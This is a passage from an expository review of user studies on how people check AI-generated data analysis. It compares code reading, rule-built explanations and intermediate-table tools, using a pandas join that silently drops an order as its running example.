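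The researchers also rated their confidence in evaluating the output. This confidence had no detectable relationship with the kind or number of checks they described. It was higher among people who had more confidence in the tool (a correlation of 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match) and among those more confident of doing the task without it (0.30). Trust in the tool may partly replace checking, or people may have left some checks out of their short written answers. Either way, a colleague's confidence in a result is poor evidence of how they checked it.

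*Vibe Analysis* (Spivak, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in interviews with 18 data visualization practitioners. Eight looked for visible errors, five spot-checked values, and five checked summary figures such as the minimum and maximum. Only two mentioned looking through the code. Some chat tools deliver a chart without its code, and some of the practitioners worked in Excel or Tableau and did not write code. One person described programs that ran but grouped the data incorrectly or used a default setting they would not have chosen, like the default that lost the shop's order 4.

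People say they want to check AI work. Of the 16 participants in the spreadsheet study by Sabouri and colleagues, 11 said they double-checked AI calculations by hand, and 12 worried about missing errors that they would have caught by doing the work themselves. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 members of the US public. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time, for example against other online sources. People can check public facts this way, but not the shop's sales by region, because no website lists the correct figures.

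### Following the steps or examining the data

Self-reports depend on what people remember and choose to mention. For *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2024), Gu, Shang and colleagues instead watched 22 analysts from a large software company check an AI system's work.

The researchers built an interface for the study. The left side showed a request and the AI's response, an explanation in English with the code and its comments behind a button. The right side showed the original table, the table after each major step and the final table. Analysts could sort and filter these tables, or open a summary with a chart of the values in each column.

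The responses came from ChatGPT's data analysis feature, then called Code Interpreter. In eight of the ten main tasks, the response contained an error. In one, the AI counted the units that customers had returned instead of the number of different products. The analysts had to imagine that an intern had written the request and was unsure whether the answer was correct. They could not ask the AI follow-up questions.

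Gu and colleagues identified two ways of checking. In procedure-oriented checking, the analyst follows the AI's steps to find out what it did, while in data-oriented checking, the analyst studies the tables to see whether the values make sense. The two differ in purpose, since an analyst following the steps may still open a table to confirm one of them.

The researchers traced 52 checks from start to finish, each by one analyst on one task. In 41 of them, the analyst started with the AI's procedure. Analysts often turned to the data after something looked wrong. In one task, the AI had to list the five top-rated Nivea products but missed those sold under the brand name "Nivea Men". An analyst who noticed this filtered the original table by brand and looked up individual products to confirm it.

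This switch was only a tendency. On 31 occasions, an analyst noticed a possible problem but had not yet confirmed an error. They then examined the data on 17 of these occasions and the procedure on the other 14. In 27 of the 52 checks, the analyst never focused mainly on the data. If the shop's owner started with the AI's explanation and found a sensible account of a join and a grouping, they might likewise have no reason to study the joined table.

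Following the AI's steps could also mislead people. In the task about returned products, one analyst used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be, reached the same wrong answer, and so accepted the result. Examining the data could raise false alarms. In a task that the AI had done correctly, another analyst did a quick mental calculation and thought that a merged table had the wrong number of rows.

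The study was not designed to measure how often people find errors, and its conditions differed from everyday work. The analysts knew that the AI might be wrong and had already seen it make a mistake in a practice task, which would make errors easier to find. But they were also working with unfamiliar data and requests they had not written, which would make errors harder to find.

### How background affects checking

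The analysts tended to check the work with skills they already had. One analyst with a finance background, who was used to tables of up to 500,000 rows, compared all the tables with one another. A software engineer wanted to go straight to the code.

Thirteen of the 22 analysts were at most "somewhat comfortable" with programming, but they didn't necessarily need to know Python to check the AI's work. One who had never used it worked out how to do the task in SQL, then compared those steps with the AI's explanation and code comments. Knowing the operations helped, whatever the language. Analysts who couldn't follow the code were less sure of their conclusions. One relied more on the original table because they couldn't tell whether the AI had produced the later tables correctly.

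These links come from observation and interviews with a small group. In their larger survey, O'Brien and colleagues found no relationship between years of programming experience and the checks people reported. This is compatible with the findings of Gu and colleagues, who looked at the kind of experience people had rather than the amount. O'Brien and colleagues did find that people with less than about four years of experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves, while those with more experience tended to trust themselves more.

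Gu and colleagues advise analysts to learn the common data operations, such as filtering, merging and grouping. They also recommend that analysts spell out what they expect and compare the result with it, using several quick checks:

- adding up rows by hand
- looking at how the values in a column are spread
- comparing a few results with the original table
- asking whether the answer fits common knowledge.

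The last of these helped an analyst spot *Jurassic World* on a list of Bollywood films. Several checks are better than one because an error can leave some patterns in the data looking normal. The expectation also needs to come from something other than the AI's explanation, or the person may repeat the AI's mistake, as happened with the returned products.

### Computed results and written explanations

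Some analysts distrusted the tables and charts because they did not know where this output came from. One called the summary charts useless and said, "I didn't really trust it". Ordinary software had drawn the charts from the tables, without a language model. Gu and colleagues therefore advise analysts to find out which parts of a response were computed by software and which were written by the model.

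The same table always produces the same chart. An intermediate table accurately records what the code did when it ran, but it can still be wrong because the model wrote that code and may have made a mistake. Gu and colleagues therefore count the intermediate tables as the AI's work, and only the charts drawn from them as the tool's. The English explanation is less reliable than either, because nothing guarantees that it matches the code or the data.

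If the AI tells the shop's owner that it matched all six orders to a region, but the joined table has five rows, the owner should trust the table.

Written explanations are still worth reading because they can reveal a misunderstanding. In a task about hotel rankings, the AI misread a column headed "2021" as each hotel's rank in that year. It listed this as an assumption, and two analysts spotted the mistake. Gu and colleagues observed that people often noticed errors faster when the AI stated its assumptions clearly. But the researchers did not deliberately vary how clearly the AI did this, so differences between the tasks could also explain the result.

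### Losing track in a long conversation

The analysts in that study checked one response at a time, but a real analysis can involve many. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) watched 15 people at a research institute clean, merge and analyse data by chatting with ChatGPT for *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*. They wanted to learn what people struggled with before they designed two new interfaces, which they tested with 18 other people.

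Conversations averaged 20 AI messages. At each turn, participants received an average of 24 lines of code and 134 words interpreting the output, and the longest piece of code was 152 lines. Participants lost track of what had happened and struggled to find the assumptions that had built up. They often had to infer an assumption from the code and then write another prompt to correct it, as they did in 36 of their 301 prompts.

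In another 57 prompts, participants asked the AI to help with checking. One, who was merging tables of national happiness scores, saw that the USA was missing from the maps and asked whether it was missing from the files too. The shop's owner has the same kind of problem with order 4, but the missing £250 is much harder to notice in a total than a missing country is on a map.

Participants also wanted an undo button. Without one, they typed requests such as "undo the last step" or asked the AI to ignore its earlier cleaning and start again.

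### Oversight before, during and after the work

People may shape a result before they check the finished version. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used AI agents to write software. They identified four kinds of oversight work, which they called a priori control, co-planning, real-time monitoring and post hoc review.

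Control in advance means setting limits before giving the agent a task. Some developers kept a file of standing instructions or a list of things the agent must never delete. Others used the default settings.

In joint planning, the developer and the agent decide together how to do the task. Developers drafted plans with the agent, split the work into small pieces, and sometimes wrote the most important lines of code themselves. They found it hard to judge how much detail to give, because the agent could miss requirements that seemed obvious to them.

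Live monitoring means watching the agent and stepping in when it goes wrong. Developers rarely did this. They glanced at the agent's activity or reacted to warning signs, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. One developer found that redirecting an agent halfway through did not work, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

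Later review, which means checking and correcting the finished work, came up most often in the interviews. Developers found it harder to review code they had not written. They also had to review the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts.

Much of this should carry over to data work. The shop's owner could give the agent a standing instruction to report any order that matches no customer, and could ask for the joined table before the totals. The need for repeated review carries over too. However, professional software teams have automated tests and organised code review to catch what one person misses, and few of the researchers surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues mentioned either.

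Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same technology company as the interviewers, and all regularly used agents. People with less experience would probably find oversight harder.

### Shortcuts in later review

The developers could not examine everything an agent produced, so they relied on four shortcuts. The table describes how Dhanorkar and colleagues saw people use each shortcut and how it could fail in the shop's case.

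| Shortcut | What developers did | How it could miss order 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the plan as a record of the work | One looked at the plan and the end result but ignored most of what happened in between. | A join followed by a grouping is the right plan. The order disappears when the code carries it out. |
| Treating passed tests as proof | One reviewed test results because that was easier than going through the code. | The tests could all pass if none included an ID that matched no customer. |
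| Glancing over the output | One skimmed the agent's reasoning and its summary of changes. | £550 and £200 are both plausible totals. |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground | One accepted the agent's use of a software library that they did not know. | An owner who doesn't know pandas has no reason to question the merge command. |

One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their results matched. This check would not have protected the shop if both agents had used the default join.

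Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because agents produce more than people can follow. Their interviews cannot show how often a shortcut lets an error through. Similar habits appear among people who work with data. One researcher in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues said that as code grew longer and more complicated, they read less of it and increasingly just ran it to see what happened.

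Kelley and colleagues cite a study by Perera and others of blind people who use AI in spreadsheets. The participants cross-checked results and consulted search engines, as sighted people do, but their checking was more complex. A tool that relies on spotting an odd value at a glance would give them little help.

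## What does the generated code tell the user?

The shop's whole calculation fits on one line of pandas:

```python
orders.merge(customers, on="customer_id").groupby("region")["amount"].sum()
```

Someone who knows a little pandas can read the line from left to right. It matches orders to customers by customer ID, groups the rows by region and adds up the amounts. Every part corresponds to something in the request for "total sales by region", and the column names are correct, but the line returns £550 for the North instead of £800.

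### Two defaults that the line doesn't mention

As in the two-line version, the join drops order 4 because pandas' `merge` defaults to `how="inner"`. Grouping defaults to `dropna=True`, which leaves out every row with no value in the grouping column.

The grouping default defeats the obvious repair to the join. Suppose a reviewer spots the inner join and adds `how="left"`, which keeps every order. Order 4 now stays in the joined table, with a blank where its region should be. The grouping drops it because of that blank, and the totals are still £550 and £200. Order 4 survives only if the reviewer changes both settings:

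```python
(orders.merge(customers, on="customer_id", how="left")
       .groupby("region", dropna=False)["amount"].sum())
```

The result now has a third line, with £250 beside "NaN", the pandas marker for a missing value. The owner still has to work out that order 4 belongs in the North, but the three figures add up to £1,000 and the problem is visible.

The missing amounts can be large. *Pandas Groupby Warning*, a tutorial, groups $8 million of sales by region and customer segment. The default grouping omits rows with no segment, which account for $981,000 of the total.

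A join can also inflate a total. If the customer table listed C01 twice, the join would produce two copies of orders 1 and 3, and the North's total would rise by £300. pandas can check for both problems, but only if whoever writes the code turns the checks on. With `validate="many_to_one"`, it checks that no customer ID occurs twice in the customer table. With `indicator=True`, it adds a column showing whether each row's ID was in one table or both. After a left join, this column would mark order 4 as "left_only".

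Code shows which columns, operations and fixed numbers a calculation uses, but not what happens when the calculation runs on the data. The same line of code would have given the right totals without the stray space in "C03 ".

Even experts can miss such a mismatch. In *SQLucid*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a mistake their first author made while testing their database tool on 100 tasks. In a task about French citizens, the query looked for people whose citizenship was "French". The query looks correct, but the database recorded the value as "France".

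### Formulas, fixed rules and model-written summaries

People who can't read pandas need the same information in another form. In a spreadsheet, an agent can leave formulas in the cells. The shop's sheet might use XLOOKUP to fetch the region beside each order and SUMIF to total each region. Each formula is an accurate record of the calculation because it is the calculation, and it sits next to the data. The #N/A beside order 4 would be a warning, but the North total would still be £550, with no error in its cell, because SUMIF adds up only the rows marked "North". Many people would not read the formulas either. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, note that most spreadsheet users probably don't use formulas regularly.

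A program can also translate code into English by fixed rules. It splits the code into operations, looks up a sentence template for each one, and fills in the names of the tables and columns. The same code always produces the same description, and the program cannot add a step that isn't in the code.

A description generated from a template omits whatever the template omits. *Dango* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a data-cleaning tool that uses templates to explain its scripts. Its template for a join names the table to merge and the column to match on, but not what happens to unmatched rows. Dango's joins keep those rows by default, whereas pandas drops them, and the same sentence would describe either. One task in the study required participants to keep only the students whose IDs were in both tables, and the explanation would have read the same whether or not the script did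 this.

A better template for the shop would be "Match orders to customers by customer ID, and drop any order without a match". The owner would then know about the rule, but would not know that it had removed an order.

A language model can write a more natural description and might mention the inner join unprompted, but it may describe what the code seems intended to do rather than what it does. Khatib, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*. They asked a model to explain a program in plain English, made a small change that altered the program's behaviour, and asked again in a fresh session. The model failed if a person could not identify the change by comparing the two descriptions.

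In one program, a function returned the first item of a heap, a list arranged so that the smallest item comes first. The researchers changed it to return the last item, and GPT-4 still described it as returning the smallest. Across 150 altered versions of 50 human-written programs, GPT-4's descriptions reflected the change 49.3% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but GPT-5.2's descriptions still reflected the change only 85.3% of the time. On a separate set of programs, GPT-4 did worse on more complex code, scoring 76.5% on single functions and 17.3% on programs that ran several tasks at once.

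Some of the failed descriptions were false, and others were true but too vague to reveal the change. Vagueness is the more likely problem for the shop, because "matched orders to customers" is true of both an inner join and a left join. The experiment does not measure how often models mention a default like the shop's, because the researchers planted changes that made the code unusual, and the shop's line is ordinary code.

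Names in the code may also mislead a model. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) warns that a model that gives too much weight to names may become less reliable when they are poor or misleading. For example, if a script stored the shop's five-row joined table as "all_orders", a model's description of the script might say that the table contained all the orders. A reader who sees only the description, like the business users in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), can't check it against the code.

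Rule-built descriptions are therefore the safer way to find out what the code does, provided that the templates cover defaults. Several research tools use them and let the user correct the code by editing the description.

### Translating the code back into a request

Liu and colleagues built an Excel add-in around an idea they call grounded abstraction matching. Abstraction matching means finding words at the level of detail that the system can act on. The add-in helps by showing the user how to phrase the request that it has just carried out. It works in four steps:

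1. The user types a request, such as "calculate average mission length" for a table of astronauts.
2. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, writes pandas code. The add-in runs it without displaying it.
3. A separate program analyses the code and translates it into numbered steps in English.
4. The user can edit the steps and send them back as a new request.

In their worked example, the steps show that the code divided each astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS" appeared in the list of missions. "STS" occurs only in the names of Space Shuttle flights, so astronauts who had never flown on the Shuttle got blank cells. The user can see the blanks, but other rows would have been wrong with no visible sign of an error. Joseph Acaba had spent 3,307 hours in space on two missions, only one of them on the Shuttle, so the code would have given him an average of 3,307 hours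 per mission instead of 1,653.5. The user corrects the step so that it counts missions by counting the commas in the list and adding one.

The steps had to be worded to work as both explanations and instructions. For instance, Python numbers list items from 0, so the add-in added 1 to each position before displaying it and subtracted 1 before sending it back. When the researchers gave the steps back to Codex, the new code produced the same output about 85% of the time. The add-in handled only one table at a time, so it could not have explained the shop's join.

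The researchers randomly assigned 24 people to two groups. One group used the translated steps, and the other used the same system with general advice on writing requests, such as breaking the task into parts and stating the form of the answer. Everyone completed all three tasks. The group with the translated steps took 32 minutes 38 seconds on average and the other group took 27 minutes 51 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The number of requests did not differ significantly either.

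The translation did change how people recovered from errors. One task was to find houses that met three conditions, and the system often applied only one or two. People who could read the steps were more likely to recognise a partial answer and build on it. Over the whole study, they moved on to a next step 19 times, compared with 7 in the other group. In another task, a participant saw from the steps that the system had counted New Orleans's Super Bowl wins using the "Host City" column instead of "Winner".

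These people found errors by reading the descriptions, but they did not reach the right answer sooner. Because everyone in both groups eventually succeeded, the study can't show whether the translation reduces how many errors people miss.

### Editing one part of a database query

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, applied a similar idea to SQL. Their tool, STEPS, splits a query into its clauses, puts them in the order in which the database carries them out, and translates each by rule. For the shop's query, its published rules would give roughly this explanation:

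1. In table orders and table customers.
2. Group the records based on the region.
3. Return the region and the sum value of amount.

An ordinary JOIN in SQL is also an inner join, but the explanation reduces it to the word "and". Each sentence is accurate, but none mentions unmatched orders.

If a step is wrong, the user rewrites the sentence that describes it. STEPS then replaces only the corresponding clause of the query. It makes simple changes, such as swapping one column name for another, without a language model. For more complicated edits, it uses a model trained to turn a sentence into a clause.

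In an automated test on Spider, a standard collection of database questions, STEPS raised the share of correct queries from 57.6% to 97.9%. A program that had the correct query simulated the user, and it found every error and described every correction perfectly. The 97.9% is therefore an upper limit for the method, not an estimate of what people would achieve.

SQLucid builds on STEPS by connecting the explanation to the data. When the user points at a column name in the explanation, SQLucid highlights that column in the database. Clicking a step shows the table after that step. Tian and colleagues added these features after three pilot users struggled to understand joins from words alone.

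The researchers tested STEPS with 24 people and SQLucid with 30. Both studies were within-subjects and used the same two older tools for comparison. Participants had ten minutes with each tool to work through eight tasks. The percentages in the table are the share of finished tasks that were correct.

| Tool | How the user corrects a query | STEPS study | SQLucid study |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | Answering questions | 3.0 tasks finished, 57% correct | 3.0 finished, 56% correct |
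| DIY | Choosing replacements from menus | 5.4 finished, 68% correct | 5.4 finished, 67% correct |
| STEPS or SQLucid | Editing the explanation | 6.7 finished, 86% correct | 6.6 finished, 85% correct |

Participants decided for themselves when a query was right, so these results reflect how well people found errors as well as how fast they worked. SQLucid's first query was correct in 48% of tasks. If that rate also held among the finished tasks, then for every 100 finished tasks, people repaired about 37 of the 52 wrong queries and accepted the other 15. They rated their confidence in their SQLucid queries at 6.42 out of 7 on average.

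Eight other people tried SQLucid with and without its links to the data. With the written explanation alone, they finished 4.9 tasks and got 81.6% of them right. With both the highlighting and the intermediate tables, they finished 6.4 and got 84.3% right. The extra displays mainly made people faster, and the gain in accuracy is too small to mean much with eight participants. ColDeco and WaitGPT, two tools for inspecting AI-written data code, also show data beside the steps.

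Neither study found that SQL experts did significantly better with these tools than people who had never used SQL. But all the participants came from universities, and the tasks only involved retrieving data, not cleaning or changing it.

### Asking questions before writing the script

Dango cleans and combines tables. The user can describe a change in a chat or demonstrate it by editing part of a table. A language model looks for ambiguities and writes multiple-choice questions about them. If the user wants to remove rows with "an excessive amount of missing values", for example, the question is what percentage counts as excessive. Dango then writes a script using a small set of operations, uses rules to generate an explanation of the script, and lets the user edit, add or delete steps. It runs the script on copies of the tables.

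Chen and colleagues tested three versions of Dango with 38 people, who did a different task with each version. The simplest version had a model-written summary that users could not edit. Another replaced the summary with editable steps generated by rules, and the full version added the questions.

| Version | Average time per task | First script wrong | Average time to fix a wrong script | Confidence (out of 7) |
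|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written summary | About 6 min 20 s | 57% | 4 min 6 s | 5.31 |
| Rule-built, editable steps | About 5 min 10 s | 49% | 2 min 41 s | 6.18 |
| Editable steps and questions | 3 min 30 s | 34% | 2 min 25 s | 6.34 |

Everyone completed their tasks with the two versions that had editable steps, while two people ran out of time with the summary. The shorter repair times suggest that the steps helped people correct a script once they knew it was wrong. Chen and colleagues introduced the rule-built wording and the editing together, so the study can't separate their effects. 53% of participants agreed that the summary accurately represented the script, and 87% agreed that the steps did. These are impressions, and the researchers did not check how many of the explanations were accurate.

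The questions instead prevented some wrong scripts from being written. This saved time, but it does not show that people became better at finding errors. Participants could try again after submitting a wrong script to the experimenter, so those who eventually succeeded might not have noticed the mistake on their own.

Programming experience made little difference on six of the seven tasks. The seventh task required running a statistical test and then removing a column if the result was significant. People with at least five years' experience took 2 minutes 10 seconds on average, and beginners took 6 minutes 53 seconds. An explanation in English removes the need to read code, but the user still has to understand the operation.

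Dango's questions would only partly help the shop's owner. The model that writes them receives the table's name, column headings and number of rows, along with the user's messages and any edits, but not the rest of the values. It could ask what to do with orders that match no customer, but could not identify order 4 as one of them.

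## What do intermediate tables reveal?

Six orders go into the shop's join and five come out. The owner can notice the loss by comparing the number of rows before and after the step, without reading the pandas code. The number of rows in the final result doesn't show the loss, because there are two, one for each region, whether or not the North's total includes order 4.

### What to count

The number that reveals the loss depends on the step. The table shows the orders as they pass through the original code and the version with a left join, which keeps order 4 but leaves its region blank.

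| Stage | Original join | Left join |
|---|---|---|
| Orders table | 6 rows, £1,000 | 6 rows, £1,000 |
| After the join | 5 rows, £750 | 6 rows, £1,000, 1 blank region |
| After grouping | 2 rows, £750 | 2 rows, £750 |

With the left join, the row count doesn't reveal the problem. It stays at six after the join, and it should fall anyway when the code groups orders by region. The blank region and the drop in the total from £1,000 to £750 do reveal it. Row counts therefore work best for checking steps that should keep every row, and totals for checking steps that condense many rows into a few.

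A lost row and a duplicated row can also cancel out in the row count. If the customer table listed C03 twice, the join would drop order 4 and duplicate order 6, so the result would still have six rows. The total would also be right, because both orders are for £250. Counting the distinct order numbers would reveal the problem, since there would be only five.

A quick look at the data can also miss the loss. Many Python users inspect a table with the pandas command `head()`, which prints the first five rows by default. For the shop, it would print five rows before the join and five after. O'Brien and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about this kind of inspection, with some describing it as a successful check and others as a source of overconfidence.

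*How Wrangling Tools Shape Wrangling* (He, Rezig and colleagues, 2026) observed 40 experienced freelancers as they cleaned data. Each used Excel, ChatGPT, OpenRefine (a data-cleaning program) or a Jupyter notebook (a document that mixes code with its output). Two notebook users found and fixed a mistake only after reviewing their intermediate outputs repeatedly. ChatGPT users had few intermediate steps to inspect, which made it harder to understand and correct the AI when it didn't do what they wanted.

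However, no tool consistently led to better data. Excel and OpenRefine keep the table on screen, but their users tended to fix problems as they noticed them rather than check the columns systematically. One Excel user started with a column simply because it had many visible gaps. Seeing the data helps people find errors that stand out, but a missing order is easy to overlook because it leaves no gap in the joined table.

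### How a tool captures each state

A programmer can add row counts by hand, but some tools do it automatically. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *WaitGPT*, describe a chat tool for data analysis that works in five steps:

1. A parser, which is a program that analyses the structure of code, finds the data operations in what the model has written, such as filters, joins and groupings.
2. The tool splits any line that chains several operations into separate statements.
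3. After each operation, it inserts a command that prints the number of rows, the number of columns and the column names.
4. It runs the code in a sandbox, an environment kept apart from the user's other work.
5. It attaches the printed information to the operation, and links the operation to its line of code.

For the shop, the second and third steps would produce something like this:

```python
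print(len(orders))     # 6
joined = orders.merge(customers, on="customer_id")
print(len(joined))     # 5
totals = joined.groupby("region")["amount"].sum()
print(len(totals))     # 2
```

These counts come from ordinary software, not from the model.

Keeping the full tables as well as the counts takes storage space. *NoteFlow* (2025) presents a tool that charts how data changes during an analysis and saves every intermediate table by default. A loop can produce a great many tables, so the tool keeps only those from the first and last rounds. An error confined to a middle round could escape notice. The tool also records what enters and leaves a user-defined function, but not what happens inside. If the shop's code put the join and the grouping in one function, the record would show six rows going in and two coming out, as the owner would expect.

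### Splitting a formula into helper columns

*ColDeco* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues) applies the same idea to the calculation of a single column. It describes an Excel add-in for people who don't read code. The user asks for a new column in English, and a language model writes Python to fill it. The add-in shows the new values and a description built by fixed rules, but not the Python.

In their example, a user wants the initials of 11 people. With the table and columns renamed for brevity, the model's code is:

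```python
people["initials"] = (people["first"].str[0]
                      + people["middle"].str[0]
                      + people["last"].str[0])
```

Here, `.str[0]` takes the first character of text. The code works for nine of the people, including Christopher Michael Fleming, who gets "CMF". The other two have no middle name, so pandas returns a missing value for its first character. Adding a missing value to text gives another missing value, so William Smith's initials come out empty instead of "WS". Readers can't tell this from the description, which says that the column combines the first characters of the three names.

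The user can trace the fault with helper columns, which hold parts of a longer calculation. Spreadsheet users often make them by hand. ColDeco makes them by splitting the expression at its outermost operation, which in this case is the addition of the last initial:

1. The user clicks Expand. ColDeco adds one column for the first and middle initials together and another for the last initial. In William Smith's row, the last initial is "S" but the combined column is empty.
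2. The user expands the combined column. ColDeco splits it into a first initial, "W", and a middle initial, which is empty. The missing middle name is therefore the cause.

In a long table, the user might never scroll down to William Smith, so ColDeco also displays summary rows, which are examples of the different ways the code has behaved. To choose them, it splits the calculation into all its possible helper columns, whether or not the user has opened them. It then tags each value that is missing, empty, true or positive. If a column contains at most three different pieces of text, each also counts as a tag. Rows with the same tags in every column form a group, and ColDeco displays one row from each group with the group's size.

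The 11 people fall into two groups, nine with a middle name and two without. A user who looks at one example from each group will see the empty initials, however long the table is.

ColDeco could handle only one table at a time, so it could not have run the shop's join. If someone extended it to handle joins, a left join would give three groups: orders from the North, orders from the South, and order 4 by itself. But the tags would not separate a wrong amount from a right one if both were positive numbers.

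### Did helper columns improve diagnosis?

Ferdowsi and colleagues tested ColDeco with 24 spreadsheet users, most of whom had programming experience. Each person judged the results of four ready-made requests, two with helper columns and two without, and had up to seven minutes per request. The descriptions and summary rows were available throughout, so the study tested only what the helper columns added.

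Two of the four results were correct, and at least 10 of the 12 people in each condition recognised this. The other two contained a bug that affected a few rows. One of the faulty results came from a task to write "Yes" beside TV shows that were very popular, or that had a high average rating from at least 10,000 votes.

| Diagnosis of the TV task | With helper columns | Without helper columns |
|---|---|---|
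| Correct | 2 | 7 |
| Wrong | 6 | 3 |
| Ran out of time | 4 | 2 |

The difference was not statistically significant. On the other faulty task, five people diagnosed the fault correctly in one condition and six in the other. The study found no significant gain from helper columns, and results on the TV task leaned toward the condition without them.

The researchers suspect that the TV task overwhelmed participants. Its code was a chain of conditions with the bug in the last one, and participants had to expand it four times to reach the values they needed. Each expansion added columns for conditions unrelated to the bug. Participants with helper columns were also less confident in their answers here (p = 0.046), which suggests that the columns confused them more than misled them. One participant wanted to highlight part of a formula and see a helper column for only that part.

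Across both conditions, people were right in 43 of 48 attempts when the result was correct and in 20 of 48 when it was faulty. The tasks with faulty results were also harder, and people ran out of time in 16 of those attempts. Ferdowsi and colleagues tentatively conclude that users could diagnose faulty code without the time limit, but did not test this.

Participants liked ColDeco's helper columns. They rated being able to see the columns' values 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness, and one called the feature a "show-your-work button". Many found the summary rows harder to understand, and some wanted ColDeco to explain how the groups differed. These ratings show that people would probably use the features, but not that they would find more errors with them.

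### Watching an analysis as a diagram

WaitGPT displays a whole analysis as a diagram, which grows while the code is written and run. Before building it, Xie and colleagues interviewed eight people who used ChatGPT to analyse data. Seven of them hardly looked at the code while the model was writing it, and did something else until it finished.

Each operation becomes a block containing its settings. For a join, these include the two tables and the column that links them. Small grids representing the tables move from one block to the next, and their height changes in proportion to the number of rows. In the paper's example, a lecturer joins a table of students with a table of marks and sees the grid shrink. The lecturer then changes the join to use student IDs and reruns the code from the diagram, without asking the model to rewrite it.

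The shop's grid would be a sixth shorter. But if the shop had 6,000 orders and lost one, the grid would look the same, and the owner would have to open the block to see the exact count. Some users with more data analysis experience considered the grids trivial, and one asked for a small label with the table's dimensions instead.

Xie and colleagues tested WaitGPT with 12 postgraduate students, who judged whether the model's code was correct in ten tasks about employees and flights. Everyone saw the same code. Each person did five tasks with the diagram and five with a version showing only the code and its comments, so six people did each task in each version. The table gives the published percentages as numbers of people.

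| Error in the model's code | Right with the diagram (of 6) | Right with code only (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted a column as text | 5 | 2 |
| Left out a grouping condition | 3 | 3 |
| Left out a filter | 4 | 5 |
| Left duplicates in the employee data | 3 | 3 |
| Left duplicates in the flight data | 4 | 3 |
| Combined values wrongly | 5 | 5 |

On the four tasks without an error, people gave 24 correct judgements out of 24 with the diagram and 23 with code only.

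For the faulty code, the totals were 24 out of 36 with the diagram and 21 with code only. The whole difference comes from the sorting task, since both versions scored 19 out of 30 on the other five. Software sorts text character by character, which puts "10" before "9", so this kind of mistake is easy to see in a table. Xie and colleagues attribute the high score on this task to how quickly people could open the data.

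The missing filter was much harder to see. The task was to list the ten employees with the highest salaries at present, but the code failed to exclude people on leave. Every step in the diagram worked, and the final table was a plausible list of well-paid employees, so people had to think of a step that wasn't there to notice the error. On the four of six faulty tasks where the model had left something out, people scored 14 out of 24 with either version. Intermediate tables are better at exposing incorrect steps than missing ones.

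The numbers are too small to establish any of this firmly. Each person used both versions but did each task in only one, so the results for a single task compare two different groups of six. If the versions were equally good, a gap at least as wide as five against two would still occur by chance about 24% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. Even six against two would just miss the usual 0.05 threshold. A real benefit or harm could easily go undetected in a study this small.

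The results for effort were clearer. Participants found the work much less mentally demanding with the diagram (p < 0.001), although they were faster on only four of the ten tasks. Ten of the 12 also said they were more confident in the results. The small change in accuracy hardly justifies this confidence, and a more confident person has less reason to keep checking. Readable code can create false confidence too. One participant said the model's neat code "makes me lose caution for logical errors".

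Some participants asked what the diagram might leave out. WaitGPT's parser recognises common pandas operations, but it labels a custom calculation "lambda function", the Python term for a small unnamed function, without showing what it does.

### Do people need the tables or just the steps?

Dividing code into steps may help reviewers even without intermediate tables. In *PrepBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 16 people with data preparation experience each judged six solutions, four of which were wrong. They saw three as code and three as workflows, with a card for each step that gave its purpose and settings. They were right in 35 of 48 judgments of code and 41 of 48 judgments of workflows. Their average confidence was 3.6 out of 5 with code and 4.1 with workflows.

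This result is more encouraging than WaitGPT's, though it rests on a difference of six judgements. It also depends on the cards matching the code. When Xu and colleagues asked ten language models to turn correct code into workflows, the best, GPT-5.1-Codex, succeeded 67.7% of the time. Most of the failed workflows did not run, which a user would notice. But for some models, up to 13% of workflows ran and produced the wrong data. A parser with fixed rules avoids this risk for the operations it recognises. A tool that uses a model can check for such errors by running the workflow and comparing its output with the code's.

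### Live values beside the code

People who do read code can see intermediate values without leaving the code. For *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) built a Python editor called LEAP, which displays the values that each line produces and updates them whenever the user edits the code. They randomly assigned eight people to use the live display and nine to use the same editor without it. The second group could still run the code and add print statements.

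Each person had ten minutes for each of two tasks and could choose from five AI-written solutions. One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a piece of text, taking the first alphabetically if there was a tie. None of the five solutions handled ties correctly. Three people without the live display submitted a wrong program and believed it was right. One of them had not run it, and the other two had tested only one solution. One of these two also relied on a code comment describing an alphabetical tie-break that the code did not perform.

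Five of the eight people with the live display found the problem from the intermediate values, where several pairs had the same count. Only one person in the other group found it that way.

The second task used pandas to calculate statistics about dogs of different sizes. Three people without the live display ran out of time before they could work out which solutions were correct. This brought the number of failed checks to six, all in the group without the live display. The difference was not statistically significant on either task (p = 0.206 for each), but the group with the live display did better on both.

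On the pandas task, people with the live display spent a median of 14% of their time in the panel that listed the solutions, compared with 30% in the other group. Those with the live display also found the task less demanding and less frustrating. Participants explained that reading the code helps little when it uses unfamiliar commands. A shop owner who has never heard of an inner join would have the same problem. The letter task was no less demanding with the live display, partly because everyone who used it then tried to repair the code.

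Ferdowsi and colleagues used short programs and small inputs. Live values would be easy to follow for six orders, but for 200,000 rows the editor would have to summarise the values or show only some of them.

### Tracing missing values to their source

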